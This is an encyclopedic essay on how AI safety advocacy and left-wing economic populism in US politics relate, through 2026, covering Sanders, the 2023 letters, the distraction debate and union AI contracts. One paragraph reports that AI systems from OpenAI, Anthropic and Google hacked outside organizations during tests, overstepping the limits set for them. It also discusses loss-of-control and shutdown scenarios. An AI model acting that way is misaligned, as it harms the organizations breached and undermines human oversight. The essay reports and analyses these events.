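# AI safety advocacy and left-wing economic populism in US politics

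## Two movements and the question of joining them

AI safety advocacy is political work to reduce catastrophic risks from advanced artificial intelligence, above all the risk that people lose control of it. Left-wing economic populism is a politics that sets working people against billionaires and large corporations and seeks to redistribute wealth and power. In the United States the two movements developed separately, with different supporters, funding and accounts of what is wrong with AI. By the end of 2026 they shared at least one prominent spokesman. On December 2, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont, an independent and a socialist, declared AI a "national emergency" on the Senate floor. According to Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026), he warned that AI could escape human control and threaten the existence of humanity, that it could cost millions of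 jobs, and that his critics were asking the public to trust the decency of the "multibillionaires" who own the AI companies. People in both movements disagree about whether these warnings should be made together.

### AI safety advocacy

Loss of control means that AI systems act against human wishes and nobody can correct or stop them. The argument for fearing it begins with the possibility that a system good enough to do AI research could build a better successor, which could build a better one again, without human intervention. Engineers call this recursive self-improvement. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* describes one precaution against it, in which Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, will wait 14 days before using a newly trained system to research future ones. Recursive self-improvement could end in superintelligence, AI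 that exceeds human ability in most or all cognitive work. If such a system's aims differed from its makers', they might be unable to overrule it. Alignment is the work of making a system's behavior fit human values and intentions, and safety advocates doubt that anyone knows how to do it reliably for a system more capable than its designers.

The largest fear is existential risk, the risk that something kills humanity or permanently disempowers it. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel Prize-winning computer scientist, puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20%. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the danger since the early 2000s, expects everyone to die if anybody builds a sufficiently powerful system under present conditions. However, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could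 turn on humanity*, most AI experts in universities and industry see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to the species and think the forecasts overrate existing technology.

KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists several events in 2026 that made the fear less abstract. In July OpenAI disclosed that its AI had broken into the company Hugging Face with stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had hacked three organizations, and Google reported that Gemini had done the same to three companies during a test of its hacking ability. These systems crossed limits that people had intended for them, and keeping systems within such limits is part of what "control" means. But several of the break-ins happened during tests of hacking skill, and KTVU lists no case in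 which a developer tried and failed to shut a system down.

The movement's members include researchers such as Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and nonprofits such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Nate Soares work, and the Future of Life Institute. Many have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use quantitative reasoning to work out how to do the most good. The Philadelphia Inquirer names Dustin Moskovitz, a cofounder of Facebook, and Jaan Tallinn, an early employee of Skype, as its most influential donors, and reports that wealthy backers spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade to get elite institutions to take existential risk seriously. Protest groups such as PauseAI are newer and small. Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* calls "Stop the AI Race", held in San Francisco in March 2026, the largest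 AI safety protest in US history. About 200 people came, up from about 25 at earlier protests.

The AI safety movement is small partly by choice. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* describes an "inside game" in which advocates took jobs in AI companies, government and think tanks and tried to persuade the people around them. The online essay *Should AI safety be a mass movement?* gives the reasons for this approach. If the public splits into a pro-safety and an anti-safety party, advocates lose the second party's cooperation and have to work within the first party's ideology. Most people respond to what affects their daily lives, and harm from AI may become concrete only when it is too late to prevent. The essay draws here on the philosopher Toby Ord's point that small pandemics come before large ones and serve as warnings, whereas unaligned AI may be all or nothing. Lobbying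 officials is also quicker than changing national opinion, which matters if little time remains. The essay's best evidence is that bureaucrats already manage the risks of asteroid impacts and biological weapons without any popular demand.

Another worry, which had some basis, was that publicity would itself start an AI race. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* points out that Nick Bostrom's bestseller *Superintelligence* (2014) helped to motivate the founding of OpenAI. Working through access to officials produced results for a time, including transparency rules in President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, but President Trump rescinded the order. The policy had lasted only as long as the officials behind it stayed in office. That experience, together with a well-funded industry lobby, led part of the movement to seek support from voters.

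### Left-wing economic populism

Populism has no agreed definition. In a talk on his book *The Populist Explosion*, the journalist John Judis (2017) said that a conflict between "the people" and an elite distinguishes populism, though who belongs to each group varies from case to case. Left-wing populism joins the middle and bottom of society against the top, as the People's Party did in the 1890s and Occupy Wall Street did with its 99 percent. *Parsing populism*, an older essay from the British think tank IPPR, noted that in the United States the word mostly suggests an egalitarian left at odds with a centrist Democratic Party.

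Applied to AI, the populist account starts with ownership. A few companies own the most capable systems and the computers that run them, and they need to earn back the hundreds of billions of dollars they have invested. Sanders thinks they will do so by replacing workers. Axios' *Inside the Democratic resistance on AI* quotes him telling a rally in Maine in May 2026 that the function of AI and robotics "is to replace human labor." On this view, the owners keep the savings, while workers lose wages and towns near new data centers, the buildings that house AI computers, pay more for electricity. The owners can then spend some of their gains on elections to keep Congress from changing this arrangement. They do this mainly through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs backed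 by investors and AI executives, had reported more than $75 million by spring 2026, according to Transformer.

None of this depends on AI being an extraordinary technology. Brian Merchant, who writes a newsletter on technology and labor, told Understanding AI that many in the labor movement see AI as the "latest iteration in automation or surveillance technology." Sanders has gone further than most of his allies. In *Bernie Sanders, America's unlikely AI oracle*, Hayward (2026) noted that Sanders had moved from attacking "oligarchs" to attacking "AI oligarchs," and counted him among the few progressives who had grasped how far AI might change politics.

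Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York has focused on data centers, and at a congressional hearing she once held up jars of brown water from a Georgia county with a Meta facility. Senator Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts wants to tax AI companies. Representative Greg Casar of Texas, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, the organization of left-wing Democrats in Congress, has his own tax proposal. They do not agree on everything. Representative Ro Khanna of California, for example, calls data centers largely "extractive" but has not asked for a halt to building them.

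Unions are a looser part of this camp. They have won their clearest victories in contracts, such as the one that ended the 2023 screenwriters' strike and banned studios from using generative AI to replace writers. Merchant doubted that Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO, the largest federation of US unions, could say clearly what AI policy she wanted. Shuler did appear with Sanders and Randi Weingarten of the American Federation of Teachers at the Pro-Human Assembly, a Washington event in September 2026, according to the World Socialist Web Site's *The “Pro-Human Assembly” on AI* (2026), which attacked them for it.

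Populists differ from the Democratic center in how they treat AI companies. They name the companies as adversaries, fight their data centers and reject their campaign money. Other Democrats also regulate AI. Axios reported that Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois was about to sign a major AI safety bill. When Governor Gavin Newsom of California issued an executive order on AI, labor organizations objected that studying AI's effects on workers was not enough.

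Right-wing populists also attack the companies. According to Judis, they differ from left-wing populists in that they also accuse the elite of coddling a third group. Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, followed Sanders onto the stage at the Pro-Human Assembly and said that Americans would no longer be "supplicants to the oligarchs" (Curi 2026, *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*). Sanders had just called for a treaty with China to pause advanced AI, but Bannon demanded that the United States cut China off from American chips and technology and allow it "no free ride." China has a role in Bannon's speech similar to that of the third group, though it is not the kind of group Judis had in mind.

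"Populist" is an imperfect label for the left-wing side as well. *Populist or Socialist Voters?* (2026), a preprint based on a survey of 800 likely voters in New York City, found that socialist attitudes and support for redistribution were the strongest predictors of support for Zohran Mamdani, the democratic socialist who became the city's mayor. Some of the voters left-wing politicians mobilize may want a particular economic program more than a fight with an elite.

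### Three degrees of alliance

Two movements can work together while agreeing on very little, so it helps to distinguish a shared demand from a shared opponent or a shared explanation.

Suppose residents of a rural Indiana county and a chapter of a safety group both petition for a ban on new data centers there. The residents worry about their electric bills, while the chapter wants fewer computers available for training AI. If the developer builds in the next county instead, the residents have won and stop campaigning, but the chapter has gained almost nothing.

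The demands in this field are easy to confuse. A data center moratorium is a temporary local, state or national ban on building the facilities, though companies could keep improving their models in the ones they already own. A pause is a halt to developing more capable AI, which could still allow new data centers. A delay by one firm is more limited than either. In November 2026 Anthropic held back the general release of new advanced models and put off early training of its next one by six weeks. Common Dreams described this as halting development, but KTVU quotes the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calling a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable." Both movements have reason to resist preemption, a federal rule that prevents states from passing or enforcing their own AI laws. Some demands appear in messaging bills, which sponsors introduce to state a position, with little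 prospect of passing them.

Groups with different goals can work together against a shared opponent. For example, a nurses' union that wants limits on chatbots in hospitals and computer scientists who want outside experts to test new models could both campaign against an AI company's super PAC. They could publish the same list of donations and knock on the same doors through several elections. The company could still end the alliance by signing a good contract with the nurses. Sanders and Bannon stood together in roughly this way, against a shared opponent.

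A shared explanation would join the movements more closely. For example, a warehouse workers' union and a safety nonprofit might issue a joint statement arguing that companies replace workers without compensation and release systems without adequate tests because they gain from being first and bear little of the harm. The statement would add that the public must be able to overrule companies on both. Partners who agreed on this could respond to a new problem in the same way, but each would have to accept a claim it had previously left to the other.

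Several organizers say the two movements already share an explanation of the problem. Alex McCoy, who leads left-wing coalition work at the advocacy group Humans First, told Transformer that lost jobs, surveillance and data centers are "symptoms" and that the disease is a set of unaccountable billionaires who are concentrating power. In *I was Zohran’s campaign manager*, themayadecline (2026), who managed Mamdani's general-election campaign, argued that any rule strong enough to reduce existential risk would also reduce the companies' profits, so safety advocates face the same fight as labor. This is a good argument that the movements share an opponent, but a weaker account of the danger. Profit may explain why companies hurry, but on the usual safety view a superintelligence built by a government laboratory or a workers' cooperative could just as well escape control. And a perfectly obedient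 AI owned by five billionaires would not resolve the populist complaint about concentrated power.

The two accounts come closest on power concentration, the gathering of economic, political or military power in a few hands through control of AI. Common Dreams' *'Global Financial Crisis?* reproduces the definition of superintelligence that Sanders uses, which covers AI that surpasses people "across most domains" and AI able to destroy or disempower humanity, "including by overthrowing the federal government." This definition leaves room for both accounts because an AI might do that for its own ends or on its owner's orders.

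### The trade

Populists can offer AI safety advocates voters and organization. According to The Connector's *Will Mamdani's Movement Avoid "the Obama Trap"?*, more than 100,000 volunteers knocked on over 3 million doors for Mamdani. By comparison, 200 people marched in San Francisco. Mamdani's volunteers turned out for a mayoral candidate and might not turn out over AI, but no safety organization has a comparable volunteer base to call on.

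Safety advocates can offer money and people who understand the technology. The blogger thezvi reports in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* that Casar began to take existential risk seriously after reading *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Soares. The post also reports that about six members of Congress dropped in on one meeting with Soares to ask how much time was left.

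Cooperation hurts each side by associating it with the other's claims. Water use is the most common objection to data centers in press accounts of local opposition, yet Understanding AI concludes that data centers use little water compared with factories or farms, and many safety advocates agree. Researchers whose influence depends on being right could lose some of it by joining a campaign that makes this objection. They may also lose Republican support. Some fear movement capture, in which allies whose concerns are more popular than the founders' take over a movement's agenda. Leicht stresses this danger in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*.

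The claim that AI could cause human extinction is the awkward one for the populists. Research by the Seismic Foundation, cited in The Philadelphia Inquirer, found that the public ranks extinction lowest among its worries about AI, and Merchant said that Sanders's remarks on it were "alienating" to some on the labor left. Many leftists dismiss such warnings as "criti-hype" that flatters the industry, a charge that Jacobin's *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026) disputes. A related objection, the distraction argument, is that talk of extinction draws attention and money away from harms already happening. This argument is familiar from AI ethics, the research and advocacy tradition that deals with present problems such as discrimination, surveillance and exploitation.

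The money is also awkward, because Moskovitz and Tallinn are rich men from the technology industry who both invested early in Anthropic, which had a stock market value of about $1.3 trillion by late November 2026. A populist who accepts help from their side of the debate has to explain why these fortunes differ from the ones he attacks. That may have become easier as the movement and the company became less close. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) described mounting criticism of Anthropic from the safety community, once its closest ally.

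Historians of these years can answer some narrow questions about the two movements, though not whether superintelligence would be fatal. Did the movements together pass or block any law that one of them could not have managed alone? When a bill included both sets of demands, which ones survived? Did the donors and the canvassers support the same candidates or rival ones? Are voters who worry about jobs and electric bills more or less willing to restrain superintelligence when they hear both arguments at once? How many people in either camp came to believe the other's explanation, rather than tolerating it for the sake of a vote?

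## Until 2023: AI risk and inequality are argued by separate camps

### Two research fields

Long before senators and super PACs took up the dangers of AI, academics were arguing about them in two fields that seldom worked together. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces AI safety to philosophers such as Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who asked what would happen if machines became more capable than people. Bostrom expected the outcome to be either very good or catastrophic, so he wanted researchers to solve alignment before anyone built such a machine. Yudkowsky developed a more pessimistic view, largely online, and in 2009 he started LessWrong, a forum where many later safety researchers first met these ideas.

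AI safety entered mainstream machine learning in 2016 with *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, co-written by Dario Amodei, who now heads Anthropic. The paper turned the philosophers' worry into engineering problems. For example, a system may do damage as a side effect of its task or exploit a flaw in how its designers reward it, and people may be unable to supervise work they cannot fully check. Roytburg and Miller connect each problem to an older fear. They link side effects to Bostrom's imagined machine that turns the world into paperclips because its makers asked for paperclips.

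AI safety advocacy drew much of its moral argument from effective altruism and much of its money from technology industry fortunes. The Musk Foundation was the Future of Life Institute's largest listed donor in 2021, giving about $4.2 million, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*.

AI ethics came out of critical theory and the social study of science. Its researchers examined systems that companies and governments were already using. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found that commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. The field's two main conferences began that year (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, 2026).

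If a bank's lending software refused most applicants from a poor district, the two fields would approach the problem differently. A safety researcher would suspect that the designers had specified the wrong objective and would look for a better way to specify and test it. An ethics researcher would suspect that the software had learned from decades of discriminatory lending, and would also ask who had chosen the objective and whether a rejected applicant could appeal.

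Some ethics researchers experienced corporate power first-hand. Gebru and the computer scientist Margaret Mitchell were leading Google's ethical AI team when they wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (published in 2021) with the linguists Emily Bender and Angelina McMillan-Major. The paper argued that large language models string words together without understanding them, absorb prejudice from their training data and use a great deal of energy. Gebru left Google in December 2020 in a dispute over the paper. She said Google had fired her, while Google said she had resigned. The company dismissed Mitchell two months later.

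People in AI safety and their critics in AI ethics disagreed about whether to take jobs in AI companies and money from the industry's investors, but party politics does not explain the distance between the fields. About 2,500 people answered the effective altruism movement's own survey in 2019, and roughly 72% placed themselves on the left or center-left and about 3% on the right or center-right. Effective altruists are a wider group than AI safety advocates, so the figures are only a rough guide, but many people in safety probably voted for the same candidates as their critics in ethics.

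### The letters of 2023

The disagreement became public after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated March 22, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not agree to one. More than 2,000 people, including Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk, signed within days, and the count later passed 31,000.

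Parts of the letter could have come from an economic populist. It asked whether society should "automate away all the jobs, including the fulfilling ones" and said that "unelected tech leaders" must not make such decisions. It called for companies to be liable for harm, and it cited *Stochastic Parrots* first in its evidence that AI poses profound risks. However, it made no demands about wages or ownership, and its proposal for economic disruption was "well-resourced institutions" to help society cope.

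Mitchell and her co-authors objected to this use of *Stochastic Parrots*. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell said the letter promoted a narrative about AI that benefits the institute's supporters. She added that ignoring present harms is "a privilege that some of us don't have." On March 31 the four published a joint reply through the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Gebru had founded after leaving Google.

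DAIR (2023) named three harms that the letter had passed over: the exploitation of workers and taking of data without permission to make products that profited a few firms, synthetic media that reproduced oppression and polluted public information, and a concentration of power that made inequality worse. DAIR wanted companies to document their training data and answer for what their systems produce. It also wanted the people most affected to have a say, such as gig workers and the contractors who develop trauma from filtering a model's outputs. It argued that society had no duty to adapt to the race to build larger models, because that race was a set of choices "driven by the profit motive."

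The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) appeared the same day. The institute answered "Absolutely not" to the question of whether it was unconcerned about present harms. It listed discrimination, concentrated economic power and effects on labor among the harms that deserve work, and pointed to its support for the European Union's AI Act.

Both camps wanted labels on synthetic media and liability for developers, and both rejected rule by technology executives. But each camp's main demands did little to advance the other's goals. A six-month pause on training would not have raised a content moderator's pay. A company could have published its training data, compensated everyone it harmed and still trained a more dangerous system.

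Two months later, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced a much shorter text, a single sentence that called for making the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority," alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Fortune (2023) counted more than 300 signatories, including Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio as well as Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Amodei. In the preamble to the *Statement on AI Risk*, the center said it wanted to open up discussion and show how many experts took the most severe risks seriously.

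The statement proposed no policy, which made it easy to sign. It also left out jobs and concentrated power, which the March letter had at least mentioned. The heads of the AI companies, whom that letter was meant to restrain, were now warning the public themselves while they continued to build the systems. This did much to persuade critics that the warning served the industry's interests.

### The distraction argument

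The complaint that extinction talk distracts from present harm predates the letters. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, cite a 2016 version in which Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo warned that misplaced fears could divert resources. Experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* also worried that vivid stories about superintelligence distracted the public from pressing issues. A June 2023 editorial in *Nature* made the same complaint, urging readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday," a line that *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes.

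Critics usually made the argument in a few sentences of an interview or opinion piece. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set it out formally:

1. Talk of existential risk (a) increases hype and investment, (b) lets technology executives dominate policy debate while they argue for regulating themselves, (c) lets AI companies turn public discussion toward the future, and (d) leads politicians to write laws about future systems.
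2. If such talk has these effects, it distracts from addressing the harms AI causes today.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true, but Swoboda and colleagues think that neither has much support. Uuk, a co-author, works at the Future of Life Institute, an organization that the argument targets.

They accept that funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, while the warnings spread. They think ChatGPT explains both, since it attracted investors and frightened people at the same time. That is plausible for 2023, but it does not explain the earlier period, when Bostrom's book on superintelligence helped to motivate the founding of OpenAI.

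Executives have a large voice in AI policy, which Swoboda and colleagues attribute to wealth and existing influence. Tobacco and energy executives also dominated debates about their industries, but they did it by playing down risks. A company that exaggerated its product's danger to avoid regulation would be taking a strange gamble, because frightened legislators might regulate it more. Critics can answer that the gamble makes sense if the company expects to help write the rules, or expects them to apply only to future systems.

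On whether companies steer discussion toward the future, Swoboda and colleagues point out that firms also worry about present embarrassments. Google took Gemini's image generator offline in February 2024 after it produced historically inaccurate pictures. This shows only that companies respond to bad publicity, and is little evidence of what they ask for in private meetings with officials.

The paper's examples of legislation are better. President Biden's executive order dealt with bias, fraud and lost jobs as well as catastrophic risk. In California, Governor Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk from the largest models.

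The second premise depends on whether attention to one danger reduces attention to another. Swoboda and colleagues think it often does not, and cite steady or growing public interest in AI ethics and continued funding for ethics organizations. They admit some trade-offs. For instance, an official who prioritizes removing prejudice from training data may be choosing a measure that does nothing about loss of control. Their evidence also can't rule out that ethics funding, even if it grew, ended up lower than it would have been if nobody had talked about extinction.

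The formal version also leaves out that moving attention to a new danger is a distraction only if the danger deserves less attention than it gets. Someone who accepts Hinton's estimate of the chance of extinction would want resources to move, even at some cost to other causes, so much of the dispute about distraction is about that probability. Most critics therefore also hold that the danger is remote. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, whom Swoboda and colleagues quote, called the idea that AI could destroy humanity "very unlikely and speculative."

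The camps also disagree about whose problems should come first. Roytburg and Miller say the critics fear "deferred justice," in which marginalized people who already suffer harm must postpone their claims until a speculative harm has been dealt with. Even someone who takes extinction seriously can think this divides the burden unfairly.

### The charge that safety serves billionaires

A harsher criticism concerns motives. In their March reply, Gebru and her *Stochastic Parrots* co-authors called longtermism, the view that shaping the far future is a leading moral priority, a "dangerous ideology" that ignores actual harm. They associated the Future of Life Institute with a vision of enhanced posthumans who colonize space. Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres later named this family of ideas "TESCREAL", for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism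 and longtermism. In a 2024 paper they argued that these movements share roots in twentieth-century eugenics, and that their followers use the promise of utopia or the threat of apocalypse to justify a race for artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most things people can. In their account, the people who fear superintelligence and those who want to build it have the same outlook, and both direct money and authority to a small, rich group.

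There was evidence for the part of the charge about money and position. Musk's foundation was the largest listed donor to the organization that wrote the pause letter. Musk signed the letter, then announced his own AI company, xAI, that July. According to Swoboda and colleagues, Gebru also questioned the credibility of people who praised AI's potential and then warned of its dangers.

The charge fits other people badly. Hinton left Google in May 2023 so he could criticize the industry freely. Laboratories that followed the March letter would have stopped training their most valuable products. The argument about loss of control does not depend on longtermism either, because a parent who cares nothing about the distant future still has a reason to oppose a technology that might kill her children.

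The TESCREAL label also groups people who want to halt AI with people who want to speed it up. That may be useful for a history of ideas, but it does little to help a legislator choose between the two positions. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn against the "oversimplified" belief that all safety researchers hold a strong form of longtermism, and equally against the belief that all ethics researchers deny what AI can do.

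The narrower claim that donors influence which problems researchers study is more persuasive. Researchers who depend on technology investors could honestly conclude that AI is dangerous and still neglect the question of who should own it. In 2026, left-wing critics of Sanders again raised the issue of the interests behind the extinction warning.

### What the experiments measured

Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested one part of the distraction argument, the claim that reading about extinction makes people worry less about present harms. Between February and June 2024 they ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants, and they registered their hypotheses in advance. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

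Each treatment group read five news headlines with short introductions about existential risks, immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, or benefits of AI. A control group read nothing. To keep the style constant, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of *The New York Times*. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how much it would matter.

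The existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential disaster by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not reduce concern about immediate harm. Ratings of AI's capability to cause such harm rose by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, though the 0.12 rise was not statistically significant after correction for the number of hypotheses. People in all groups thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

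One result did support the distraction argument. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, with a corrected p-value of .051, just above the usual .05 threshold. Hoes and Gilardi repeated the measurement with the larger third sample and found a small, insignificant difference in the opposite direction. The original result was probably noise, but it is a good starting point for anyone who wants to pursue the distraction argument.

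Some safety advocates took the matter as settled. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* reported the finding and said the distraction claim "simply is not true." That goes too far, because participants could rate every danger highly without choosing among them. A foundation with $10 million to give away has to choose, as does a Senate committee with time for two hearings. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people see AI, concludes that the experiments count against distraction in individual minds but leave open its effects on funding, expertise and the attention of regulators. Reading five headlines in one sitting is also a weak substitute for years of news coverage.

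To test whether concern about catastrophic risk distracts institutions from present harms, researchers would have to track budgets and legislation. They could check, for example, whether foundations that began funding work on catastrophic risk cut their grants on discrimination, or whether legislators who took up extinction risk dropped their bills on workplace surveillance. Neither Hoes and Gilardi nor Swoboda and colleagues did this.

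### How far apart the researchers were

Roytburg and Miller report that 83.1% of collaborations among AI safety and AI ethics researchers took place within one camp. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve computer science conferences held between 2020 and 2025, and used keywords and then a language model to pick out the 6,442 that dealt with safety or ethics. Their analysis covered the 4,564 researchers who had written at least two of those papers. Of all pairs made up of one safety and one ethics researcher, 16.9% were connected within five co-authorship links, compared with the 21.5% expected if the safety and ethics labels were random.

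These figures slightly overstate the separation. Just over half of the 4,564 authors used keywords from both fields in their papers. Roytburg and Miller also stress that a few people connect the fields, since the best-connected 5% of authors lay on 88.1% of the shortest paths between the camps. But when they shuffled the labels at random, the figure was still 86.4%. Most co-author networks have a few well-connected people at the center, so we can learn little from this about safety and ethics in particular.

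Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh examined the content of 1,775 papers from the two main ethics conferences and 1,780 safety papers from an existing collection and from 35 laboratories and researchers. They used a language model to score each paper on how seriously it discussed the other field and how far it combined the two fields' concerns. Of all the papers, 95.4% did neither to any real extent. Of the remaining 163, 72 placed the two sets of concerns side by side, 59 tried to bring them together and 32 attacked the other field. Ethics papers were about four times as likely as safety papers to attack the other field, but only 1.48% of them did so.

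The scores are approximate. When the researchers scored a sample of 272 papers themselves, their agreement with the model was modest at first and became substantial only after they read the model's explanations and changed some of their own scores. Many of the 95.4% must also be technical papers, such as those on errors in image recognition, that had no reason to mention the other field.

Even so, the two studies suggest that the public fight of 2023 was unusual. Most researchers in the two fields ignored each other. A legislator who wanted one bill on both discrimination and loss of control would therefore have found few experts who had worked on the two together. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also found that research on AI's effects on working conditions was much more prominent in the ethics papers than in the safety papers.

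### An early case for alliance

When GPT-4 came out, Gideon Futerman tried to persuade effective altruists that they and their critics shared a cause and should form a political coalition against the AI companies. Others had already proposed that the two camps share research. Futerman had worked on solar geoengineering (cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight) and called himself a non-expert on AI governance.

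Futerman's argument was meant to work whichever side was right about the technology. If language models are only "stochastic parrots," companies are using the dream of superintelligence to excuse the harm their crude products do. If superintelligence is close, the same companies are risking everyone's lives. In both cases a few firms are making decisions for the public without its consent, and the remedy is to slow them down and put them under public control. Futerman thought that ethics researchers had been right about the source of the danger, and that safety advocates could add urgency and a reason to intervene during research, before a product was on sale.

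He suggested using competition law, copyright suits, liability, protest and limits on computing power. He cited his own field as a precedent, where he said small and poorly funded coalitions had held back geoengineering for at least a decade. The comparison makes the plan look somewhat easier than it is, because geoengineering had no product with millions of paying customers and no investors waiting for a return.

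One objection to such a coalition is that members stop saying things their allies find strange, which damages honest thinking. That is a real drawback, though allies also know things a small, like-minded group does not. Some of Futerman's tactics can also succeed for one partner and fail for the other. If a copyright suit ends with a company paying for a license, the artists have won something, but the training continues. The case for alliance is most convincing for measures that stop or slow a company. Concentrated power, which is central to his argument, became common ground again in the 2026 debate over public ownership of AI companies.

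### Hollywood's contracts

Unions took up AI while the two fields were still at odds. The Writers Guild of America went on strike on May 2, 2023, four weeks before the extinction statement, and stayed out until September 27. The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, struck from July 14 to November 9. Pay from streaming was a central issue in both strikes, and AI became another.

The writers won rules on specific workplace uses of AI. Studios may not treat AI-generated text as a writer's source material, a practice that could have reduced the writer's pay and credit. They may not require writers to use AI, and they must disclose when material they give writers is AI-generated. Writers may use AI themselves if the studio agrees. The actors' contract requires studios to obtain consent and pay for digital replicas of performers. Studios must also notify the union and give it a chance to bargain before using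 a wholly synthetic performer in a human role. Some actors thought this too weak because it allowed synthetic performers at all, but about 78% of those who voted approved the contract.

The unions and studios did not have to agree about superintelligence to reach these terms. The unions could also stop film and television production, which gave them leverage that the pause letter's signatories lacked. The major AI laboratories did not pause, while the studios signed contracts that the unions could enforce through arbitration.

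But the contracts governed the use of AI in one industry, for about three years, and did not restrict what AI companies could build. The writers' contract left open whether studios could train AI on their scripts, though the guild reserved the right to object. Illustrators whose pictures had been used to train image generators were in a weaker position, because most were freelancers with no common employer to strike against. Three of them had sued the makers of such generators in January 2023.

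## 2024–2025: The first joint campaigns over state AI laws

### A socialist case for AI safety

Gideon Futerman had argued to effective altruists for a coalition. In January 2024, the freelance journalist Garrison Lovely made a similar case to socialists in a Jacobin cover story titled *Can Humanity Survive AI?* Lovely (2024) complained that the left had been "conspicuously quiet" about the possibility that advanced AI could kill everyone. Socialists wrote about discrimination and automation, but he thought they were giving up their say over more powerful systems to the technologists who took those systems seriously.

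Lovely argues that the first company to build an AI that could do most jobs, without wages or breaks, could take much of the market. Making such a system safe takes staff, time and computing power that the company could use to get ahead of its rivals. If the system fails disastrously, most of the harm falls on people who never bought it. A careful company therefore risks losing to a careless one, and even executives who fear the technology have a reason to hurry. Lovely quotes Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, who doubted that "intentions particularly matter" under such pressure.

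Lovely gives two examples from 2023. Google rushed out its chatbot Bard in response to Microsoft's new search engine, although employees had called Bard "a pathological liar." In November, the nonprofit board that controlled OpenAI fired Sam Altman. The board had a legal duty to humanity rather than to investors. Microsoft, the company's main investor, offered to hire the whole staff. Within a week Altman was back, and most of the directors who had fired him were gone. Lovely accepts later reports that the directors distrusted Altman and were not reacting to an immediate danger. The episode is therefore weak evidence of how companies treat safety warnings, but it is good evidence that a large investor wins when it disagrees with a charitable board.

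Lovely argued that the profit motive would also make a dangerous AI system hard to shut down. In response to the common claim that someone could simply unplug it, he said that an AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would probably be the most valuable thing in the world and might be harder to unplug than the New York Stock Exchange. He concluded that the real conflict was "capitalism versus humanity," with AI ethics and AI safety groups on the same side.

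Lovely also disputed the suspicion that talk of extinction is a marketing trick. Most of the nearly 700 signatories of the 2023 extinction statement were academics, and the only one who ran a publicly traded company was Dustin Moskovitz, then head of the software firm Asana. Nobody from Amazon, Apple or IBM had signed. If large companies do have bad motives, Lovely thought it more plausible that they prefer the danger to be abstract and far off, as the ethics researcher Deborah Raji suggested to him. He disclosed that he had once received a grant from a fund that Moskovitz's foundation helps finance.

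At least one prominent socialist, Nathan Robinson, the editor of the left-wing magazine Current Affairs, became more receptive to concerns about AI risk. According to the critical blog post *Nathan Robinson's Primary Argument Against AI Risk*, he had dismissed the risk as science fiction when Lovely raised it in an earlier Jacobin article. But when he interviewed Lovely in *What Harms Will AI Cause, and What Can We Do About Them?*, he said that since ChatGPT he better understood why someone would study the dangers. He also said that only the state, or perhaps a militant union, could control what companies do. Other left-wing writers were still rejecting the extinction warning in 2026.

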